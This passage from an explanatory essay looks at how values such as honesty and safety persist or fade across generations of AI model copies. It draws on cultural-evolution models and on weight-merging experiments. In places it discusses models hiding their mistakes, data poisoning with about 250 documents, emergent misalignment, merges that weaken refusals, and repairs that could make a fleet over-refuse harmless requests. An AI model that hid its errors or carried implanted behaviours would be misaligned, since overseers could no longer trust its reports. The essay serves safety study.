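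| Fresh examples per generation | Share of the source's diversity kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

In Gilestro's simulation, which had 1,000 items and 200 inherited samples per generation, ten fresh examples kept about 95% of the diversity. According to the formula, ten would also be enough with two million inherited samples. Conservation biologists' rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, is also a number rather than a percentage. The curve has no point at which a lineage suddenly becomes safe, so any threshold is a choice about how much diversity to keep.

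A lineage with a large sample takes a very long time to reach the final level given by the formula. Each generation closes roughly (2*m* + 1)/*n* of the remaining gap. With ten fresh examples, this takes on the order of ten generations when *n* is 200 but nearly 100,000 when *n* is two million. The formula therefore matters most for lineages that fine-tune on small sets of examples.

A rare trait can disappear even when most of the overall diversity is preserved. A trait with frequency *p* in the source appears at least once among *m* fresh examples with probability 1 − e<sup>−mp</sup>. If the trait occurs in one example in 10,000, then 10,000 fresh examples per generation, or 1/*p*, give it a 63% chance of appearing, and about 30,000 give it a 95% chance. Ten random examples, which keep 95% of the overall diversity, would include the trait about once in a thousand generations. Gilestro calls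 1/*p* a lower bound on the number of fresh examples needed, because drift can remove a lone example in the next generation.

A developer can preserve a trait with far fewer examples by choosing ones that show that trait. Gilestro split the 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of choosing the same number of fresh examples. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the examples came from that topic, compared with 7% when the examples were spread evenly across all ten. Small numbers of examples can also do harm. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can implant a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models train on twenty times more data than the smallest.

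The training examples that preserve a trait have to come from a fixed source. In Gilestro's simulation, a population that adopted its own depleted output as its new standard never recovered what it had lost. Stored examples from the original training or new answers from a reference copy would qualify, but answers from the latest merged model would not.

Only the number of fresh examples matters under drift, which has no direction, but if learning steadily weakens a value, their share of the total matters instead. Suppose that examples inherited from the previous generation keep the value with a fidelity of 0.99, and that every fresh example shows it. If fresh examples make up a share *q* of the total, the value settles at *q*/(1 − 0.99(1 − *q*)), the same formula as for rediscovery. Ten fresh examples hold the value at 83% alongside 200 inherited ones, but at 0.05% alongside two million.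 Trained networks, which have their own biases, also gained from fresh data more gradually than Gilestro's exact model did.

### Population size and the loss of skills

Larger populations lose fewer traits to chance, and they may also be better at keeping difficult skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed this to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools when Europeans arrived. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) puts their whole toolkit at about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and then the bone tools disappeared. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and Henrich argues that this left too few people learning from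 one another to keep difficult skills.

In Henrich's model, all *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. The results also vary, with a spread of β, so a lucky few do better than their teacher. From the Price equation, a general formula for change in a population's average, Henrich derives the change in average skill per generation:

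$$\Delta\bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the benefit of having many learners, since the best of a large group is likely to be further above the rest. Average skill rises only if *N* exceeds e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>. Take β as 1, and suppose that the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, Henrich's estimate for Tasmania:

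| Skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy (α = 7) | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder to copy (α = 8) | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The smaller population keeps improving at the easier skill while it loses the harder one. Henrich sees the same pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly as bone tools disappeared.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its use for Tasmania. They point out that its result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. Population size makes no difference if learners copy only their parents or follow the majority, and if they copy at random it matters only within a certain range. Studies suggest that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had allowed for learners who sometimes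 copy a parent, and found that this slowed the change without moving the threshold, but that finding does not cover societies where nearly all learning comes from parents.

The Tasmanian evidence is also weaker than it appears. Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which take more skill. Vaesen and colleagues also reviewed eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for complex culture, such as environmental risk, and only two of them found an effect of population size.

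These objections count heavily against the model as an account of prehistory, but much less against its use for a fleet. A developer can score every copy and duplicate the best one, which is what Henrich assumed. For a skill that the developer scores, going from 100 copies to 10,000 would add 4.6β to the change in each generation. For a value that nobody scores and that is unrelated to the score, the chosen copy is effectively random. The formula then applies with *N* equal to 1, so a larger fleet brings no benefit.

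### What learners find easy to believe

Besides missing a trait or learning it less well, learners may fill gaps in what they have seen with whatever seems likely to them. Over many generations, these guesses can outweigh what the first teacher taught. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied this in a chain of learners. Each learner sees examples from the one before, decides which language (or other trait) produced them, and then produces examples for the next. Learners start with a prior, which is the probability they give each possibility before seeing any examples, and then use Bayes' rule to raise or lower those probabilities based on the examples.

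Suppose that a model either reports its mistakes or hides them. Each learner sees one example of its teacher's conduct, and the example is misleading 10% of the time. The learner's prior gives reporting a probability of only 20%. If it sees a report, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

If the example shows a hidden mistake, the probability falls to about 0.03. Suppose the learner then adopts each habit with the probability it has calculated. Allowing for misleading examples, the learner reports mistakes 63% of the time if its teacher reports them, and 9% of the time if its teacher hides them.

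For any two traits, write *u* for the probability that a generation loses the first trait and *v* for the probability that a generation without it acquires it. Griffiths and Kalish show that the long-run probability of the first trait is

$$\theta = \frac{v}{u + v}$$

Here *u* is about 0.374 and *v* about 0.094, so θ is 0.20, the same as the prior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that when learners choose in this way, the chain always converges on the prior, as long as every trait can eventually give way to every other. The first teacher's examples are a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner in the chain.

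Each generation multiplies the distance from the final level by 1 − *u* − *v*, so more faithful learning slows the change but doesn't alter the final level. If *u* is 0.008 and *v* is 0.002, a lineage that starts out reporting every mistake still reports about 49% of them after 100 generations, but it will eventually approach the same 20%. The one-teacher model is the special case where *v* is zero, so the trait never returns once it is lost.

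The proof requires all learners to share the same prior and to choose traits in proportion to their probabilities. If they always choose the most likely trait instead, the outcome also depends on how much evidence passes between generations, and the chain can exaggerate the learners' bias. If each learner draws on several teachers, the outcome no longer reflects the prior alone. However, the basic prediction held in an experiment with people, reported in *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007). Participants learned a relation between quantities from earlier participants' answers, and the chains converged on the relation people were already inclined to expect.

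Griffiths and Kalish count as a prior anything that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another, such as limited memory or the learning method itself. For a language model, that would include its earlier training. If a developer starts each generation from the same base model and trains it on the previous generation's output, the base model supplies a fixed prior and the theorem should roughly apply. If each generation instead starts from the previous generation's weights, the prior can change, and the theorem does not give a fixed end point.

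### Faithful copying or shared biases

Researchers in cultural evolution disagree about why traditions last. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) describes the two main positions. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson attribute stability to sufficiently faithful copying. Others who share their approach add that learners prefer to copy some people or practices over others, which makes up for copying errors. Dan Sperber and Nicolas Claidière put more weight on how people change what they receive. If most people change it in the same direction, they can keep rebuilding a tradition that nobody copies accurately.

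Acerbi and colleagues call such changes convergent transformation, and give the example of English words that enter Hawaiian. Speakers fit the words to the sounds of their own language, so *r* becomes *l*, *b* and *f* become *p*, and *t*, *d*, *s*, *z* and *g* become *k*. A second speaker who heard only the English word would probably make the same changes.

Acerbi and colleagues simulated 100 items placed at random on a square, with position representing features such as the length and width of an arrowhead. At each step, new items replaced the old ones. When the changes from old to new tended towards the centre, a stable cluster formed, even though the items were not accurate copies and none had an advantage over the others. Faithful copying and convergent transformation could also work together. But when items were copied without selection, even a weak tendency towards the centre accounted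 for most of the stability.

Accurate copying is not enough to keep a trait stable, because small errors add up. If each copy differs from its source by a random error of typical size 1, the typical distance from the original is about 10 after 100 generations and about 100 after 10,000. If each generation also moves 10% of the way back towards a fixed point, the typical distance never exceeds 2.3.

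The two explanations lead to different expectations for copies that share a training history:

| Situation | If stability comes from faithful copying | If it comes from shared biases |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages start with different values | They stay different, apart from random errors | They become more alike |
| The base model's biases work against a value | The value lasts as long as copying is accurate | The value fades in every lineage |
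| One lineage loses a value | Another lineage has to pass it back | The value returns if the biases favour it |
| A tester compares the copies with one another | Differences expose the errors | All the copies may have moved together |

Shared biases should matter more in a fleet than in a human society, because the copies start with identical weights, while people's minds differ from the start. Copies would keep recreating a value that the base model readily learns, even after bad examples, but they would all tend to lose one that safety training had added against the base model's tendencies. The examples most damaging to safety seem to pull a model back towards its state before safety training, which points to the second outcome, at least for refusals.

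Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a conclusion. A developer can measure something close to this by counting how many examples it takes to train a value out of one copy, and how many it then takes to train the value back in. If removing the value takes 50 examples and restoring it takes 500, the copies are probably biased against it, and copying them more faithfully would only delay its loss.

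## What does averaging weights do to a value that only some copies hold?

A copy that learns from examples either picks up a trait or misses it. If a developer averages the copies' weights instead, every copy can end up with a weaker form of the trait. Before modern genetics, many biologists thought that children inherited a similar blend of their parents' traits, and a critic of Darwin worked out how blending would affect a rare trait.

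### Jenkin's objection and Mendel's answer

In his 1867 review of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed. One animal has a trait that doubles its chance of surviving, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, but it will still probably die. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary animal, and their offspring are halfway between the two, with half the advantage. The advantage halves again with each generation until it is too small to matter.

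Biologists now call this blending inheritance. Jenkin did not think it would hold back common traits. If half of the animals shared even a slight advantage, that advantage would probably be a little more common among the survivors. He also conceded that a rare trait would soon take over the species if every descendant kept it at full strength, but he thought this contrary to ordinary experience.

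Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas showed that heredity can work that way. Parents pass on discrete units, now called genes, and a child receives a given unit whole or not at all. Memorial University's *Gregor Mendel 1867*, a teaching page, works through an example where a favoured gene doubles in number every generation, so the trait spreads instead of fading.

Blending preserves the total amount of a trait. In a population of constant size, each animal has two offspring on average, so an animal with one unit of a trait has two offspring with half a unit each and four grandchildren with a quarter each, for a total of one unit in each generation. But blending reduces the differences between individuals, which selection needs. The University of Utah's reading guide *Jenkin’s “swamping” argument* puts the loss at half the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) per generation.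 If two unrelated parents come from a population with variance *V*, their average has variance (*V* + *V*)/4, or *V*/2.

### Dilution in a fleet

Copying a model file passes on every weight whole, as Mendelian inheritance does with genes. Averaging is closer to blending inheritance, with every copy as a parent. If only one of *N* copies has changed a weight, the average keeps 1/*N* of that change, as happened to copy C's second weight in the toy merge. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. If *k* copies have made the same change, the average keeps *k*/*N* of it.

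In a fleet, the dilution happens all at once. After the merge, every copy has the same weights, so merging again does not weaken the change further. Suppose one copy in a fleet of 100 learns a new value and the merge leaves 1% of the update in every copy. If that copy relearns the value in full each generation, and the others learn nothing that affects it, the fleet reaches half of the full update after 69 generations. A fleet of 10,000 takes about 6,900 generations.

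Averaging favors the fleet's original values, because every copy inherits them from the shared starting model. If one copy in 100 loses its honesty, the merged weights keep 99% of what honesty training added, and the faulty copy regains most of it from the merge. The same averaging weakens a new value that only one copy has learned.

### A toy model of bias and noise

Averaging affects changes that all the copies share differently from changes that only some have. A toy model, simpler than any real fleet, shows the difference. Each copy has a score for some value, such as honesty. In every generation, each score moves by a shared bias *b*, plus independent random noise with mean zero and variance *s*². The developer then averages all *N* copies and redeploys the result. We assume that the merged model's score is the average of the copies' scores.

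The sum of *N* independent random amounts has a variance of *Ns*², and dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², which leaves *s*²/*N*. The noise from separate generations adds up in the same way, so after *T* generations the fleet's score is

$$x_T = x_0 + Tb + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{variance of the noise} = \frac{Ts^2}{N}$$

Suppose the copies merge 1,000 times. The noise in one copy is typically 1 point per generation, and the shared bias is 0.01 points away from honesty.

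| Copies averaged | Movement from the shared bias | Typical random movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 31.6 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 10 points | 0.3 points |

Averaging 10,000 copies makes the random noise 100 times smaller but doesn't reduce the bias they share. In a single generation, the bias is a hundredth of the noise in one copy, so a tester who examined that copy would almost certainly miss it. After 1,000 generations, the bias has moved the fleet more than 30 times as far as the noise typically would.

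Merging also makes the bias easier to detect. The ratio of the movement from bias to the typical random movement is *b*√(*NT*)/*s*, which here equals √*T*. If the test is accurate, comparing the merged model with a saved original would show a gap of three times the typical random movement after nine generations. A single copy that never merged would take 90,000 generations to reach the same ratio.

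The assumption of independent noise is generous. Copies that serve similar customers or read the same news will make some of the same errors. If the noise in any two copies has a correlation of ρ, the variance added per generation is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

With a correlation of only 0.01, averaging 10,000 copies reduces the noise no more than averaging 99 independent copies would. Adding copies beyond the first few hundred would then make the fleet only slightly more stable.

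### Shared and unshared learning in real models

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested whether averaging keeps what models have in common and loses the rest. They used BERT and GPT-2, which are small language models by current standards. They trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and planted shortcuts in part of the data. In one version, one made-up word marked negative reviews and another marked positive ones.

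In one experiment, researchers trained six models, each with a different shortcut, and averaged their weights. The averaged model lost nearly all the shortcuts and judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the original models did. In another test, two models had one shortcut in common and one each that the other lacked. Their average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two. Training a single model on the combined data from the first six models removed only a few of the shortcuts. So copies that pool their data may keep a habit they would have lost by averaging their weights.

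Memorized text followed the same pattern. Zaman and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models on 3,000 news passages each, 1,000 of which appeared in all three sets. On their measure, a model scores 1.00 on a passage it has memorized no more than the original GPT-2 has, and lower on one it has memorized more. Each model scored 0.22 on its training passages. The merged model scored 0.24 on the shared passages but about 0.66 on those used to train only one of the three models.

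Their test of social bias is the closest they come to testing values. They trained one model on tweets in which positive labels went mostly to male authors, and another on tweets in which they went mostly to young authors. Merging the two cut the first model's gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047 and the second model's age bias from 0.185 to 0.063, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. If both models had the same bias, the merged model would be expected to keep it.

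More recent results from Yuan and colleagues fit this pattern in models with 7 billion weights. The table compares their three agents with two merges. One is a plain linear combination of the task vectors, and the other follows their rule, which averages each weight only over the agents that changed it.

| Test | Base | Coding agent | Tool agent | Memory agent | Plain merge | Their rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
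| Writing code (LiveBench) | 28.4 | 37.7 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 38.3 |
| Multiple function calls (BFCL) | 55.0 | 51.5 | 89.0 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 91.5 |
| Questions on long documents (HotpotQA) | 60.9 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 78.9 | 69.5 | 75.8 |

All three agents had become better at writing code, and the plain merge scored nearly as high as the best of them. Only one agent had learned to make multiple function calls, and the merge kept 43% of its gain, compared with 48% for questions on long documents. Both figures are higher than the one-third that simple dilution would suggest, so the loss of a skill need not match the dilution of the weights.

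Yuan and colleagues also tested dilution directly. They took the weights that only one agent had changed and added only those changes to the base model. This improved that agent's skill and hardly affected the other skills. When they reduced the same changes to a third of their size, most of the improvement disappeared.

Their rule avoids much of this dilution, but it works less well as a fleet grows. Suppose each of 100 copies changes a random 3.2% of the weights, the share that the coding agent changed. Only 4% of a copy's changes would then fall on weights that no other copy had changed, and on average three other copies would have changed the same weight. With 10,000 copies, about 320 others would have changed it. The rule also preserves one copy's bad habits as faithfully as its good ones.

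### Why behaviour does not follow the average

The toy model assumed that averaging the weights also averages the behaviour. This may not hold in a neural network. Each layer transforms the output of the one before it, so a small change in the weights can have almost no effect on one behaviour and a large effect on another.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured this by mixing instruction-tuned models with their base models. The toxicity test, ToxiGen, covers hate speech, including kinds that avoid obvious slurs. A higher score means the model is safer. The other test measures whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a minimum word count.

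| Share of the tuned model in the mix | Gemma 3 12B: toxicity test | Gemma 3 12B: instructions followed | Qwen2.5 7B: toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 19.4% | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5% | 58.5 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 55.5% | 58.3 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 76.2% | 58.1 |
| 100% (tuned) | 86.4 | 77.1% | 82.8 |

Mixing in the base model's weights at 10% removed about two-thirds of Gemma's gain on the toxicity test and all of Qwen's, but barely changed Gemma's ability to follow instructions. At 50%, Gemma kept about half of its gain in following instructions and almost none of its gain on toxicity.

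Averaging nine tuned copies with one that has returned completely to the base gives nearly the same weights as the 90% mix, so a value can be very common in a fleet and still lose much of its effect. But a copy that only learns a new job would not normally move all the way back to the base, so most merges should cause smaller losses. The test may also be coarse. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 as a base model and in the 10%, 20% and 30% mixes, which suggests that the score had reached a floor. The test also does not measure refusals or honesty, which might follow different curves.

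Instruction tuning had made the models overconfident, and Hu and colleagues partly corrected this by mixing in some of the base model. On a difficult knowledge test, the 50% mix of Gemma answered 44.1% of questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for the tuned model, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about half as large. Hu and colleagues recommend 50% as a reasonable default but warn developers to test safety separately. A developer who checked only accuracy and confidence could choose that mix without noticing that the improvement on toxicity was gone.

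Making the update larger to compensate for dilution has limits. When Hu and colleagues scaled the instruction-tuning update to 1.1 times its original size, the model followed 75.4% of instructions. At twice the original size, it followed only 10.3%, and its score on hard mathematics problems fell almost to zero.

### Updates that interfere

A merge can also damage a skill whose own update remains at full strength. Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Not to Interfere*, fine-tuned eight image classifiers from one starting model. They took the classifier that reads house numbers and added the other seven classifiers' updates without reducing its own. As they increased the added updates to full strength, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. This test isolates interference from dilution, but it is severe, because an ordinary average would have added each of the seven updates at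 only an eighth of its strength.

This happened because each expert's training had also changed its answers on the other experts' images. Before the merge, Ramesh and colleagues trained each expert further to match its own earlier answers on its task and the starting model's answers on everything else. With updates from experts trained this way, the house-number expert kept 94.9% accuracy.

The effect of this remedy on a value would depend on where the value came from. If the starting model is already honest, the extra training should help a coding copy stay honest outside its coding work. But if one copy has learned a new form of honesty, the same training would confine the new form to that copy's own tasks, although honesty ought to apply everywhere.

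Copies can make incompatible changes even when they learn the same task. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, examined all 2,415 pairs of 70 image models that had learned one task with different training settings. They used a merging rule that moves the average back towards the starting model when the two updates disagree. If *c* is the cosine similarity of the updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, the rule multiplies their average by

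$$\frac{2c}{1 + c}$$

At a similarity of 0.5, this rule keeps two-thirds of the average, and at 0 it keeps nothing. The merged model beat both parents on familiar and unfamiliar images only for some well-aligned pairs, and many other merges did worse than the better parent on both kinds of image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that merging works when updates agree. But a rule that depends on agreement would weaken a value that only one copy had learned even more than plain averaging does, because it could remove the change entirely.

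### Averaging, choosing one parent, and routing

A developer could also let each new model learn from one randomly chosen parent. Gilestro compared this with learning from the average of all the parents' outputs. In the comparison, each parent has kept a rare item with probability *q*, and the item makes up a share *p* of the output of any parent that kept it. The child's expected share is *qp* with either method. To see how often the item reaches the child at all, we can use an example with ten parents, a *q* of 0.1 and 200 training examples.

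| Share of the output of a parent that has the item | Chance of reaching the child from one random parent | Chance from the average of ten parents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 9.8% | 28.5% |

Averaging ten parents makes a rare item up to ten times as likely to be in the mixture, but correspondingly weaker when it is there. Gilestro proves that these two effects cancel out for sufficiently rare items. For more common items, averaging helps because the child can often pick them up even at reduced strength. The proof covers averaged outputs and applies to averaged weights only by analogy, but it suggests that adding more parents would not preserve conduct that rarely appears in any parent's output.

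Routing, which sends each question to the right specialist, avoids dilution by keeping the specialists separate. Gilestro trained adapters for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and compared routing between them with averaging them. On hard tasks, with a base model of 7 billion weights, routing answered 50% of questions correctly, while averaging answered 41%, the same as the best single specialist. On easy tasks, the two methods did equally well at that size, because the base model could already answer many of the questions. With a base model of 0.5 billion weights, routing did better even on easy tasks. The gap on hard tasks was largest with an unrelated base model of 1.7 billion weights, where routing answered 33% correctly and averaging answered 17%.

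On the easy tasks, averaging still beat any single specialist. The merged models scored 65% overall with the smallest base model and 87% with the largest, compared with 59% and 81% for the best specialists. With the smallest base, only the merged models were competent at all three kinds of task. Gilestro attributes the difference between averaging and routing to dilution, which does little harm when the base model can already do a task and a lot of harm when only one specialist can.

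These experiments measured skills, and routing works less well for values. A router can recognize an arithmetic question, but almost any request can give a model an opportunity to be dishonest. Routing therefore protects a general value such as honesty only if every specialist has it.

### Common values and local ones

Averaging weights best protects values that nearly every copy inherits and that copies lose only occasionally and independently. It gives no protection when the same training pressure weakens a value in every copy. It also tends to remove values that only a few copies have learned, whether or not anyone wants to keep them.

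Values that copies learn in only one setting are especially easy to lose through averaging. Suppose that ten copies in a fleet of 1,000 work in hospitals and learn to be more careful with patients' records. If the other copies learn nothing similar, the merged model keeps 1% of the change in their weights. The hospitals then receive the merged model, so they too lose most of the extra care their copies had learned. If copies elsewhere learn to share records more freely, the two changes may partly cancel, leaving an average that suits neither group.

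A developer could keep the hospitals' update in a separate adapter and leave it out of the merge. If the developer wants every copy to handle records with the same care, it could train them all to do so before merging, or train the merged model afterwards, as Cohere did to repair the side effects of its merges.

The developer could find out which values need this treatment by repeating the mixing experiment on the fleet's own model, adding 5%, 10% and 20% of a version without the value and testing the behaviour each time. If honesty barely changes at 20%, some copies can lose it without much effect on the merged model. But almost every copy has to keep it if honesty collapses at 5%, as the toxicity scores nearly did at 10%.

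## Can one unsafe model spoil a merge?

Averaging protects a value best when nearly every copy holds it. But many merges combine only two or three models, and one of them may answer harmful requests freely. Sometimes this does little damage, and sometimes it leaves the merged model less safe than any of the originals. The outcome depends largely on how the developer chose the merging coefficients and whether the other models have the same flaw.

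### The first direct test

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, paired general models that usually refuse harmful requests with specialists that refuse less often. The pairs were Mistral-7B-Instruct with MAmmoTH-2, a science and mathematics specialist, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist. Each model answered 1,733 harmful prompts, and its safety score is the percentage of answers that a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged safe. With that many prompts, sampling error is about one point.

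The merges below used TIES, a standard method that drops the smallest changes in each task vector, picks the better-supported direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. The researchers chose the coefficients in three ways. They tried many combinations and kept the merge that was most accurate in the specialist's subject, ran an automated search scored on domain questions, and repeated that search with harmful questions added.

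| Model | Mistral pair: safety | Mistral pair: science accuracy | Llama pair: safety | Llama pair: biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General parent | 91.5 | 49.6 | 97.9 | 68.9 |
| Specialist parent | 64.8 | 53.1 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
| Mean of the parents | 78.2 | 51.4 | 73.1 | 70.4 |
| Merge, many combinations tried | 72.7 | 53.7 | 89.3 | 74.1 |
| Merge, tuned on domain data | 61.6 | 52.0 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
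| Merge, tuned on domain and safety data | 78.1 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 73.6 |

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", fits the Mistral pair better than the Llama pair. Without automated tuning, the Mistral merge scored 5.5 points below the mean of its parents and kept only 30% of the safer parent's advantage. The Llama merge scored 16 points above the mean and kept 83%, even though its unsafe parent was much worse than Mistral's. The coefficients varied between merges, so the mean serves only as a point of comparison.

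### Why tuning for skill can lower safety

The automated search tries several sets of coefficients, scores the resulting merges, and then tries new sets close to the best ones. If the score measures only skill, the search cannot distinguish between equally skilled merges that differ in safety. In the Llama pair, for example, the two tuned merges differed by 0.4 points in accuracy and 16.2 points in safety.

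The search may also have favoured the unsafe parent. The specialist wrote the answers to the domain questions, so a merge scored better the more closely it reproduced them, and giving the specialist a larger coefficient is an easy way to do that. This is an inference, but it fits the Mistral pair, where the merge tuned on domain data was slightly less safe than MAmmoTH itself. The choice of questions also mattered. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the questions the specialist had written with real ones from biology and medical benchmarks, the Llama merge's safety score rose from 79.8 to 89.7, still without any safety data.

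One merge of three models was less safe than any of its parents, though nobody had tried to make it unsafe. The parents were Mistral, MAmmoTH and WizardMath, a mathematics specialist, with safety scores of 91.6, 65.0 and 80.0 respectively. The merge was tuned only on domain data and scored 49.1, almost 16 points below MAmmoTH.

In safety-aware merging, the search also optimizes for safety. Hammoud and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful questions, gave them to all the parents, and used a parent's refusal as the correct answer. With these examples added, the three-parent merge scored 76.6. Its accuracy on a science reasoning test also rose, from 56.2% to 59.6%, so the unsafe merge had not gained skill by being less safe. The researchers suggest that the extra examples kept the search from overfitting to the domain questions.

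This remedy needs at least one parent that refuses, because the method discards any question that every parent answers. In a fleet, a reference copy could supply the refusals. Better coefficients also cannot fully repair every merge. The merged Mistral pair recovered only to the mean of its parents, more than 13 points below Mistral itself.

### Merging as a repair

Developers can also use merging to restore safety that a specialist model has lost. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, add two task vectors to a base model at full strength, whereas averaging would scale both down. One vector comes from the specialist and the other from a general-purpose, safety-trained version of the same base model. For Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance, the merged model was as safe as the general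 model and lost little specialist skill. Interpolating between the specialist and the general model produced similar skill but was about 10% less safe.

The method also made a Qwen 2.5 coding model safer, but it reduced the safety and mathematical ability of a Qwen 2.5 mathematics model. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to changes in the weights. They also note that their aligned Llama model was nearly perfect on the safety tests, so merging with a less safe model might improve safety less. The same Llama model was the safe parent in the better of Hammoud and colleagues' two pairs, which may have helped that merge too.

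SafeMERGE repairs only the parts of a model that seem to need it. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, begin with the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base. For each layer *i*, this difference defines a set of directions associated with safety. They project the adapter's change to the layer, ΔWᵢ, onto those directions and calculate the cosine similarity between the change and its projection:

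$$\rho_i = \cos(\Delta W_i,\; C_i\,\Delta W_i)$$

Here *Cᵢ* is the projection. A low ρᵢ means that fine-tuning moved the layer mostly in other directions. The method blends only the layers whose ρᵢ falls below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, with the matching layers of a second adapter trained on safe answers to harmful requests.

The table shows models that Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The figures for harmful answers are the percentages of responses that were unsafe on a test called DirectHarm.

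| Model | Harmful answers: original | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE | Mathematics score: after fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |

Training on harmless arithmetic had made all four models less safe, and the repair reversed most or all of the damage with almost no loss of skill. The direction of each layer's change mattered more than its size. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by size of change instead, 17.4% of Llama 3.1's answers were still harmful and its mathematics score fell to 42.1.

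Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the originals, presumably because the second adapter also makes the model more cautious. A fleet that applied the repair after every generation might therefore refuse more and more harmless requests. The safety directions are also only approximate, since the difference between a chat model and its base includes everything the chat model learned, such as how to format an answer.

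### Adapters trained on bad advice

A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one subject can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested how much of this broad misalignment survives a merge. They merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with either one trained on risky financial advice or a harmless one, scaled to the same size. The table gives the share of the broad misalignment that remained in Qwen2.5-14B. In the financial column, 100% would mean the merged model was as misaligned as the weighted average of its two parents.

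| Share of the second adapter in the mix | Mixed with the financial adapter | Mixed with a harmless adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

An 8-billion-weight Llama model gave similar results. In an equal mix with a harmless adapter, the misalignment almost vanished, although the merge kept half of the update that had caused it. Gemma similarly lost most of its gain on the toxicity test when Hu and colleagues mixed in a little of its base model. Such a disproportionate loss helps the developer when what is lost is misalignment.

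The two harmful adapters had learned different subjects, but the merge preserved the bad disposition they shared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives a likely reason. Adapters trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Copies that pick up bad habits in different jobs could therefore share a disposition, in which case the 1/*N* rule would not apply, because it covers a change in a single copy.

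The effect of adding such updates together is not the sum of their separate effects. Nadaf summed four adapters, each trained on bad data from a different domain, and measured the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers. The sum raised it by 115.6 units, a smaller rise than three of the four adapters each produced alone. Training one adapter on all four kinds of data raised it by 128.2. This suggests that pooling bad data is somewhat riskier than merging the weights, but the evidence is weak, because training on four kinds of harmless data also raised the measure by 115.2.

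Dilution can also hide a remaining problem. With a 40% share of the harmless adapter, the Qwen model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà compared broad misalignment with narrow misalignment, such as bad medical advice, in 28 settings. The narrow kind survived significantly better in 22 and significantly worse in none. A developer who tested the merged model only with general questions could conclude that it was safe when it still gave patients dangerous advice.

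### Planted behaviour

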